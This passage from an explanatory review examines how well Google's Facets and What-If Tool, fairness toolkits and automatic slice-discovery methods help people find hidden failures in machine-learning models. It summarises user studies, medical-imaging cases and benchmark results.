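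Neither the number of attempts to use these tools nor the number of successes is known, because both can go unreported. A team that explores its model for an afternoon and finds nothing has little reason to write about it, and neither does a team that spends a week investigating an odd pattern that turns out to be harmless. Some successes also stay private, because a company that finds an embarrassing bug in its product may prefer not to announce it.

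The best-known discoveries made with the other two tools also came from Google. In the post that introduced Facets, Wexler presented the full stop in the census labels and the frog labelled "cat". Google researchers reported the associations in COCO Captions. The Boston study came from outside Google, but the students had built their model only to study the police, so they had no product to fix.

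It is also hard to tell how much the What-If Tool contributed in the company cases. The chart that exposed the swapped measurements plotted one column against another, and a programmer could have drawn it in a few lines of code. The tool helped by showing both models' predictions on screen, which made the difference obvious, but someone comparing the two models in a notebook might have noticed it too. To find out, a researcher would have to give similar people the same task, some with the tool and some without.

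### A comparison with an ordinary notebook

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, ran an experiment of this kind with 119 machine-learning practitioners, having registered their plan in advance. The participants worked in Google's online notebook service, Colab, and answered questions about a dataset and a model. A control group had an ordinary notebook. Each of the other four groups had one of these aids:

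| | Model that people can read directly | Complex model explained by SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed charts | Charts of a generalized additive model (GAM) | SHAP charts |
| Interactive tool | Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |

A GAM adds up a separate effect for each feature, so people can see each effect in a chart. The groups with fixed charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Participants with the interactive tools also settled for inaccurate answers, and they reported more mental effort and rated the tools as less usable. Kaur and colleagues had expected the interactive tools to make people think harder and answer better.

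The researchers attribute this to "satisficing", which means accepting the first answer that seems good enough. Their example uses a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The task is to find a change that would switch the model's prediction for a 37-year-old passenger from "survived" to "died". Raising the age to 70 sounds right because older passengers were less likely to survive, but it would not change the prediction for this passenger, who was travelling first class. A user could check this by entering 70 in the What-If Tool and rerunning the model, but someone who already finds the answer convincing may not bother.

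This is much better evidence about the average user than a few success stories, and it counts against the idea that a visual tool improves understanding by itself. But the 119 people were split into five groups of about 24, too few to reliably detect a difference between two similar tools. The What-If Tool group also used SHAP, which may have caused some of the errors.

The task also differed from the company cases. Participants answered set questions about a model and data that somebody else had chosen, whereas the researcher who found the missing feature already knew the model and the problem well. Previous experience of machine learning did not stop participants from satisficing, but general experience is different from knowing one dataset well. The tool may therefore help people who have firm expectations about their data and mislead those who don't, which would fit both the experiment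 and the case studies.

Kaur and colleagues also found that people who gave accurate answers tended to be less confident and more sceptical, and to rate their setup as harder to use. The analysis was exploratory, so it does not show that making a tool harder to use would make people more careful. People rated the interactive tools as less usable than the fixed charts, and still gave wrong answers when using them.

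### Faults that people miss on the screen

An earlier study tested whether data scientists could spot specific faults with the help of charts. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into an exercise based on the census data. Eleven other data scientists each received a notebook with the altered data, a trained model, a short tutorial and either the GAM charts or SHAP. The table shows how many identified each problem:

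| Problem | What the researchers did | Identified by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in badly | Set the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education both as text and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary ranges | Grouped weekly hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
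| Changes over time | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples for debugging | Asked how to improve the model, given 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

The first four problems were in the data columns, and participants identified them in only 11 of 44 cases. They did far better on the last two, which Kaur and colleagues asked about directly. The researchers' other questions also directed participants to the columns with faults. For instance, they asked how type of employer related to income, but only one person noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" meant the same thing.

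The participants did not use Google's tools, but the planted faults suggest how well those tools would have worked. Facets Overview would list the three federal names in a single chart, so viewers would have a fair chance of noticing the duplication. The duplication in education would be harder to spot, because Overview would put the text version in one table and the numeric version in another. The original census data contain both versions, so a What-If Tool user who edits one leaves the other unchanged.

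The false ages would be harder still to notice. Changing the age of one in ten high earners to 38 affects only about 2.4% of the records, so the column containing 38 in Overview's histogram would rise by at most that share of the total, which few people would notice. The change made the model's predictions spike at 38, but seven of the 11 participants did not identify the cause. The What-If Tool's standard partial dependence plot would probably not show the spike, because its ten points for ages 17 to 90 include 33 and 41 but nothing in between.

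Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists to check their findings on a larger group. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some trusted a tool because it was publicly available, or simply because it produced charts. Participants leaned towards approving a model for use even after noticing something suspicious about it, and even when the researchers had altered the explanations to make no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less often. By contrast, experience made no such difference in the 2024 experiment, though the two studies measured different things.

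### Evidence from fairness toolkits

The What-If Tool is also one of the fairness toolkits, programs that measure how a model treats different groups and often suggest ways to reduce the differences. The systematic review *A Framework for Fairness* (2021) found that few people applied such methods in practice.

Michelle Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six toolkits, including the What-If Tool, with the needs of people in industry. In the talk *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee (2021) asked whether the toolkits were suitable for commercial use. Thirunahari's slide deck about Lee and Singh's paper, *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, lists compatibility problems, poor integration with other software, unmet demand for more complex algorithms, and inadequate documentation and support. The slides describe the toolkits as a group, so some of these complaints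 may not apply to the What-If Tool. The complaint about compatibility could, because users with an unsupported model have to write the connecting code themselves.

In *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), Richardson and colleagues had 20 practitioners use fairness toolkits to make critical decisions in a simulated scenario. According to *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), Richardson's team concluded that the toolkits needed to support a wider variety of models.

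Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners think aloud as they worked with Fairlearn or IBM's AI Fairness 360, and surveyed 56 people to see how general their findings were. Participants copied example code and reshaped their own problems to fit what the toolkit could do. The What-If Tool has less code to copy, but it could encourage the same reshaping. Its threshold buttons work only with yes-or-no predictions, so a team that predicts income in dollars would have to pick a cut-off to use them. Deng and colleagues suggested adding views like those in Facets to fairness toolkits, so practitioners could explore their data there.

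#### Checking boxes

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, interviewed 30 practitioners as they worked on a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Twenty already knew Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. The other ten, who had no practical experience of algorithmic fairness, did the task without a toolkit, took a tutorial on one of the two toolkits, and then did a similar task about the use of medical services.

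Before the tutorial, the ten beginners rarely thought about fairness unprompted. Afterwards they talked about how the model's predictions might be unfair, weighed fairness measures against each other and against accuracy, and considered remedies. The toolkits were probably not the only reason for this change, because by then the beginners had also answered the interviewers' questions about harm, and some said the discussion had helped them more than the toolkit had.

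Six of the 10 beginners, four of the nine participants with moderate experience and two of the 11 most experienced took the toolkits' results at face value. They calculated every available measure without considering what it meant, and called the model satisfactory once certain ones reached a threshold, which they had often picked arbitrarily. Users of the What-If Tool could fall into the same habit, since one click applies demographic parity to any two groups, even houses with attached garages and houses with detached ones.

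How participants had learned about fairness seemed to matter more than which toolkit they used. All ten who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose their measures to suit the case. But some who had accepted the advice to look at the data first did not realise that a model's design can also create unfairness. They had heard this advice elsewhere, but it resembles PAIR's motto of debugging the data first.

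Balayn and colleagues saw no sign that the toolkits made people more or less likely to consider other concerns about harm, such as whether a hospital should use the model at all. Their sample was small and they relied on what people said in interviews, so the counts are only a rough guide to how common each habit is.

#### People who don't build models

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested a fairness tool on people closer to the audience PAIR first had in mind. They designed the tool, FairAware, with human-resources specialists and gave it to 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, and time spent on the task was the only factor that significantly predicted success.

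This suggests that more people could read the What-If Tool's comparisons if someone else supplied the model and the data. But recognising which group does worst is easier than deciding whether a bank should aim for equal opportunity or demographic parity. Verheyden and colleagues recommend building in checks on users' understanding before they make higher-stakes decisions.

### Maintenance and the Learning Interpretability Tool

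Public listings show that Google has archived the Facets code, so people can still read and copy it, but Google no longer accepts changes. The What-If Tool was last released in October 2021, and its code last changed in September 2024. The current status of Know Your Data is unclear.

Such projects are often short-lived. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) examined 61 open-source fairness tools and reported that 53% became inactive within three years. The What-If Tool was about average by that standard, as its last release came 37 months after its launch. In the same study, a classifier trained on other software projects rated about 32% of the tools as active, 63% as inactive and 5% as archived.

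These ratings measure work on the code, not use of the tool. A project was labeled active in the classifier's training data if its code had changed at least once in the previous six months. The September 2024 change to the What-If Tool would therefore have made it count as active for six months, although users had not had a new release for almost three years.

Mim and colleagues also counted the stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like. The number of new stars for the What-If Tool rose sharply at first and then gradually declined, while AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn kept gaining stars. Users can star a project without running it, so the decline is better evidence that interest in the tool fell than that its use did.

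A tool without regular maintenance can stop working as the software around it changes. Mim and colleagues describe another Google fairness project that its developers had to update for a newer version of TensorFlow. The What-If Tool depends on both notebook software and the libraries people use to build models, so changes in either could break it.

PAIR has since built much of the What-If Tool's approach into the Learning Interpretability Tool. PAIR released that tool in 2020 as the Language Interpretability Tool, for text models, and later extended it to tables and images. As in the What-If Tool, users can edit examples, compare two models side by side, draw partial dependence plots and set separate thresholds for different groups.

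The newer tool can also use information from inside a model, for example to highlight the words in a sentence that most affected a prediction. In 2019, Wexler and colleagues had called this a natural next step. Users generally have to write Python code to connect their own model and data.

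## Kinds of failure that stayed out of view

Facets, the What-If Tool and Know Your Data display properties of a sample of data, and the user decides which properties to compare. A fault can stay hidden because the display lacks the information that would reveal it, or because nobody looks at that information when it is there.

If a user who already suspected a fault could have exposed it by adding a column, the tool could show the fault but gave nobody a reason to look for it. Otherwise, the tool could not have shown it. The What-If Tool allows such columns. In an example from Wexler and colleagues, a user tags some examples "high priority" and compares their confusion matrix with the matrix for the rest.

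### Subgroups that nobody recorded

Users can slice a dataset only by groups that some column identifies. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use "hidden stratification" for data containing unrecognised subsets of cases. A model may do much worse on these subsets than its overall accuracy suggests.

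Their main example is a model that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. The model did far better on patients who already had one:

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | not given |
| With a chest drain | 94% | 90% |
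| Without a chest drain | 77% | 60% |

About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients doctors had already diagnosed and treated. Those patients are usually out of danger, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. A hospital that bought the model because of the 87% figure would have been misled about how well it worked for the patients who most needed it.

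A radiologist found the problem by looking through the model's mistakes and noticing that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. A radiologist using Facets Dive to arrange the X-rays by label and prediction might have noticed the same thing. An engineer without medical training probably would not have, and a thin tube might not be visible in a thumbnail. The radiologist who found the problem then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set as "chest drain" or "no chest drain". This in effect added the missing column, and with it the What-If Tool would have shown the gap immediately.

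Experts can also list the important subgroups in advance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall, and found that it detected only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 classed as cervical. But such a list covers only the groups its author thinks of, and might have left out chest drains.

An unrecorded group can also distort a comparison between recorded ones. If more of the men than the women in a test set have chest drains, the model may look better for men even if it treats both sexes alike. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a pneumothorax model was more confident when a drain was present, for both sexes and with or without the condition. The study therefore also compared men and women in test data where equal shares of each had drains. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language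 Models* (2026), which tests newer models that process images and text, similarly samples the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group, so that differences in the cases are not mistaken for differences in how the model treats people.

### Cues that no column describes

A model can also rely on a spurious signal, which is something in an image that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. The What-If Tool's partial dependence plots do not cover images, but loading another explanation method's results into the notebook version may seem to get around this.

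Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would reveal a cue that the user did not know about. They trained models on altered images so that they knew what each model had learned. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital's "MGH" tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in the youngest bone-age group. In others, they added stripes or blurred the background. They measured how much a model relied on a cue with this score:

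S = P(f(x with the cue) = j | f(x) ≠ j)

Here j is the class that goes with the cue. For images the model had put in another class, the score is the chance that adding the cue switches the model's answer to j. The researchers called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before. Some participants saw a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered to the model, some saw scores for how much it relied on named concepts, and some saw the most influential training examples. The rest saw only the predictions. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible cues. These are the median ratings:

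| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the spurious model. Heat maps and concept scores lowered its rating by a point compared with the normal model, but a neutral rating would hardly stop a company from releasing it. Even with a warning, only the people who saw concept scores rejected it, and those scores cover only concepts that someone has chosen to test.

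Heat maps also produced false alarms. They tended to highlight the hospital tag even when the model ignored it, so a user could have blamed the tag for an unrelated mistake. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown cues and argues, more optimistically, that some may.

A user who suspected the hospital tag could add a column for it, but the column might not show whether the model used the tag. If the tag appeared on every X-ray from the youngest group and on no others, the model could be highly accurate on X-rays with and without it, and Dive would show only that the tag and the label always went together. To test whether the model used the tag, the user would have to paste it onto an older child's X-ray, load the edited image into the What-If Tool and run the model again. This applies the same test as the score S to a single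 image.

Few people would suspect background blur. Know Your Data's sharpness signal might help reveal it, but it describes the whole picture rather than the background alone. Adebayo and colleagues also found that blur was the hardest cue for explanations to reveal, even when they tested for it directly.

### Labels that measure the wrong thing

Comparing a model's answers with the labels cannot reveal a fault in what the labels measure. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented a serious case in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care. Its designers had treated cost as a measure of need, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

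At the score where the program automatically selected patients, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The standard checks would not have found this fault. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $8,000 to treat and the other only $6,000, because she has more trouble getting appointments. With a cut-off of $7,000, a model that predicts both costs perfectly selects only the first. The What-If Tool would show an average error of zero for each patient's group, and a confusion matrix based on the cut-off would count both decisions as correct. Facets Overview would find no mismatch either, because the label is defined the same way in the training and test data. The swapped patient measurements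 went undetected for the same reason, although the swap, unlike the use of cost, was an accident.

The fairness buttons would not help as long as cost was the label. Equal opportunity, for example, would make the model select the same share of expensive patients in each group. A group whose members rarely became expensive even when they were very ill would still get too little help.

In this case, a column counting each patient's chronic conditions could have exposed the problem, and the researchers had the health records to create one. A user could have plotted those counts against the model's score and coloured the patients by race. But the user would first have had to doubt the label, and performance analysis in the What-If Tool begins with the user selecting the column that holds the "ground truth".

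The replacement column can also be flawed. Doctors record a chronic condition only after a patient sees them, so people with poor access to care may be sicker than their records show. Sometimes no better column exists. For example, there is no record of whether Boston officers would have found weapons on people they never frisked.

### Cases outside the sample

Adding a column to a dataset cannot reveal failures on examples the dataset lacks. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues reported that the models they had trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals in three of five comparisons. Someone who had loaded only test images from the original hospitals would have seen only the better results, however they grouped the images.

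A random sample can miss rare cases that are in the full dataset. The What-If Tool can handle roughly 2,000 small images. If one image in 1,000 shows a particular problem, a random sample of that size will contain two such images on average, and about 14% of samples will contain none. Two images are also too few to show whether the model has a general weakness or simply made a mistake.

A model's scores may not show that a case is unfamiliar. Suppose a simple classifier has one feature, x, and calculates its log-odds as 2x. Its training examples all had values of x between −2 and 2, so the highest score it gave any of them was about 0.98. At x = 5, the score is 0.99995, higher than for any training example, although the training data contain no evidence about what happens there.

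A user could enter x = 5 in the Datapoint Editor and see the model's score, but would have no label to check it against. Looking for uncertain predictions, as the students did with the Boston police data, would miss confident mistakes.

Data also go out of date. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that new treatments can leave new marks on medical images and that doctors may meet diseases missing from the original labels. A date column would show how a model's accuracy had changed up to the last record in the sample, but not afterwards. Most of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' 2020 study recognised the risk of using an outdated model when the researchers asked about it. To measure any loss of accuracy, they would have needed recent labelled examples, which the old data did not contain.

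### Generated text with no single right answer

Wexler and colleagues list performance measures for models that choose a class or predict a number, but a model that writes summaries does neither. Two good summaries may have few words in common, so the What-If Tool has no correct answer to put in a confusion matrix and no threshold to move. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that most automatic methods for finding weak spots have the same limitation, because their developers focused on image classification and a few narrow language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

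Generated answers are easier to check when each question has one correct reply. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 documents containing tables of staff, projects and renewal codes and asked it to find a particular code. It answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. The model was wrong 7.5% of the time when getting from a project to its code took one lookup, and 65% of the time when it took three. In several of the three-lookup cases, it gave an intermediate code instead of following the chain to the end.

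Facets could have shown this pattern if the user had given it one column for the number of lookups and another for whether the answer was correct. A program could have filled in the second column by comparing the codes.

For essays, advice or conversation, a person or another model has to judge each answer to fill the column, so the column shows only the faults that the judge looked for. Suppose a chatbot gives everyone accurate medical advice but talks down to people who write imperfect English. If the judges score only accuracy, its answers to those people will get the same marks as its answers to everyone else. The user could add a column for tone, but someone would first have to decide that tone mattered and what counted as condescending.

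### Automatic searches for failing groups

Many of these faults would have been visible with the right column, but somebody had to suspect them first. Researchers have developed many "slice discovery" methods, which search for failing groups automatically.

The search is simplest in a table, where a program can try combinations of recorded values. Images are harder to search because the program has to form the groups itself. Most methods first turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and then look for clusters with many errors.

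Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a basic version of this method on their chest X-rays. In the cluster with few errors, 84% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, compared with 17% in the cluster with many errors. A doctor comparing the two clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. The method was much less useful on X-rays of arms and hands, where the share of abnormal cases with metal hardware was 29% in one cluster and 26% in the other.

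#### Domino and its early rivals

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added a way to name the groups. It uses a model trained on pictures and text together, which gives a photograph of a snowy road and the words "snowy road" similar embeddings. Domino groups similar images on which the classifier makes similar mistakes, then looks for a phrase whose embedding is close to the group's.

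Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings in which they knew of a group that the model handled badly. Some of these groups were rare in the training data, some lacked a cue the model relied on, and some had unreliable labels. Domino found only 36% of the groups, though this was about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods found, and it named the group exactly in 35% of the settings. The researchers also assume that the training and test data come from the same source, so Domino cannot help with cases outside the sample.

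Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, compared Domino with three other methods, including their own, PlaneSpot. They deliberately mislabelled certain kinds of training image so that each model would fail on them. They did this first with computer-drawn shapes and then with photographs from COCO:

| Method | Failing groups found, drawn shapes | False leads, drawn shapes | Failing groups found, photographs |
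|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

All four methods did much worse on photographs, although Plumb and colleagues had relaxed the standard for success. With the drawn shapes, the groups a method reported had to cover at least 80% of a failing group, and only reported groups in which at least 80% of the images belonged to that failing group counted. With photographs, both thresholds were 50%. The methods also found a smaller share of the failures when a model had several, and they often merged separate failures into one group.

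The low rates of false leads apply only to the drawn shapes, and they exclude tests in which a method found none of the failures. Nobody can calculate the rate for ordinary photographs without knowing all of a model's weaknesses, because a group that looks like a false lead may be a real weakness that the researchers did not plant.

#### What people made of the groups

Finding a group of failures is only useful if someone can work out what its members have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether 15 computer science students could do this for a model that detected objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images and wrote descriptions of where the model seemed to fail, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then found other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if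 the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| How the images were chosen | Correct descriptions | False leads |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the model's mistakes | 35% | 65% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 51% |
| Domino | 73% | 27% |

Only Domino did significantly better than the random mistakes. Some of the false leads may have been real but smaller weaknesses, and others may have been due to chance. The researchers sometimes had only 15 matching photographs, which gives a standard error of up to 13 percentage points for the model's accuracy.

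Groups of images that were easy to describe were no more likely to reveal a real weakness. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Because these methods look for errors, they can pick out unrepresentative images. If a model recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people, a method could display only the other 10% and give the impression that the model always fails on such photos.

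Students also disagreed about what they saw. Three students looked at each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups that Domino and PlaneSpot produced. Johnson and colleagues recommend testing each description on new images, including ones that might contradict it, before acting on it.

#### Language models that propose the groups

Several newer methods use language models to suggest what failing examples have in common. *LADDER* (2024) looks for groups that lack an attribute a model relies on, such as pneumothorax patients without chest tubes, and reports better results than earlier methods, especially on medical images. *HiBug2* (2025) uses GPT to propose attributes and tag the images, then searches combinations of the tags. A What-If Tool user would have had to think of these attributes and add them as columns.

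*HiBug2* acknowledges that GPT sometimes tags images wrongly, but argues that a few mistakes will not change a group's average much. That is reasonable if the mistakes are random. But if GPT misses the same faint chest drains as the model under test, the group tagged as having no drains will include patients who have them, and the comparison will be wrong in a consistent direction.

*GH-ESD* (2025) adds a check for models that locate objects in pictures. A language model suggests patterns of failure, and a vision-language model tries to match each one to specific parts of the images. The test set contains real failures that experts have marked, which are closer to what happens in ordinary use than failures planted by researchers.

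People can also take part in the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of toxic comments that a language model misjudged. Their program chose which errors to show an annotator, who said whether they belonged to the same group. On several groups, it achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available annotations. People had already defined the groups, so the result is better evidence that the method saves labour than that it can discover something unexpected.

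Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object to relying on a separate language model for the explanation, because a phrase may describe the failing images well but be unrelated to why the model failed. Their method works on models that first predict a set of named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and use only those to reach an answer. It finds the concepts that most affect the wrong answers, groups the errors by those concepts and names the groups after them.

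They report that the method recovers known biases better than earlier methods. But it requires a special type of model and can only identify concepts on that model's list. If the list did not include chest drains, the method could not identify them as the cause.

Embeddings have a similar weakness. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a scanner produced an image. If those differences cause errors, a search that uses the network's own embeddings may find little trace of the differences.

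It is hard to say how much the newer methods improve on Domino's 36%. *HiBug2* notes that they work so differently that direct comparison is difficult, and calls for a standard benchmark. Many are also still limited to classification. *CASPER* (2026), which selects tests for systems built on language models, criticizes two of the methods it reviews for this.

#### Separating real patterns from chance

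A program that checks thousands of groups will find some with high error rates by chance. Repantis and colleagues developed a procedure called JANUS to test suspected patterns before anyone reports them. It starts with a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and calculates how much the error rate differs between examples with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes and no answers among the examples to create decoys, which show how large a difference can arise by chance.

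If D of the K decoys and R of the L real properties show a difference above some threshold, the estimated share of false leads is:

F = (L / K) × D / R

Suppose six of 10 real properties and four of 200 decoys pass. The estimate is then (10/200) × 4/6, or about 3%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate to 10% or less. It then checks the surviving properties on examples it has set aside, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points.

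In the test with renewal codes, JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of which involved long chains of lookups. Repantis and colleagues then tried JANUS on samples from two public question sets, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. SliceLine, a 2021 method that searches combinations of recorded properties, found groups with high error rates in both, but JANUS confirmed none of the 7 properties it tested on MuSiQue or the 41 it tested on LongBench v2.

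SliceLine's groups may have been false leads, but JANUS could also have missed real ones. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors to remove any real pattern, JANUS still reported at least one pattern in 2.6% of trials based on MuSiQue and 8.5% based on LongBench v2. A standard statistical correction did so in 1.6% and 1.4%. They also simulated data in which one property raised the error rate by 15 percentage points, and JANUS confirmed the effect less than 10% of the time. With samples of 150 and 115 questions, the difference had to reach about 36 and 46 points respectively for JANUS to find it in four out of five simulations.
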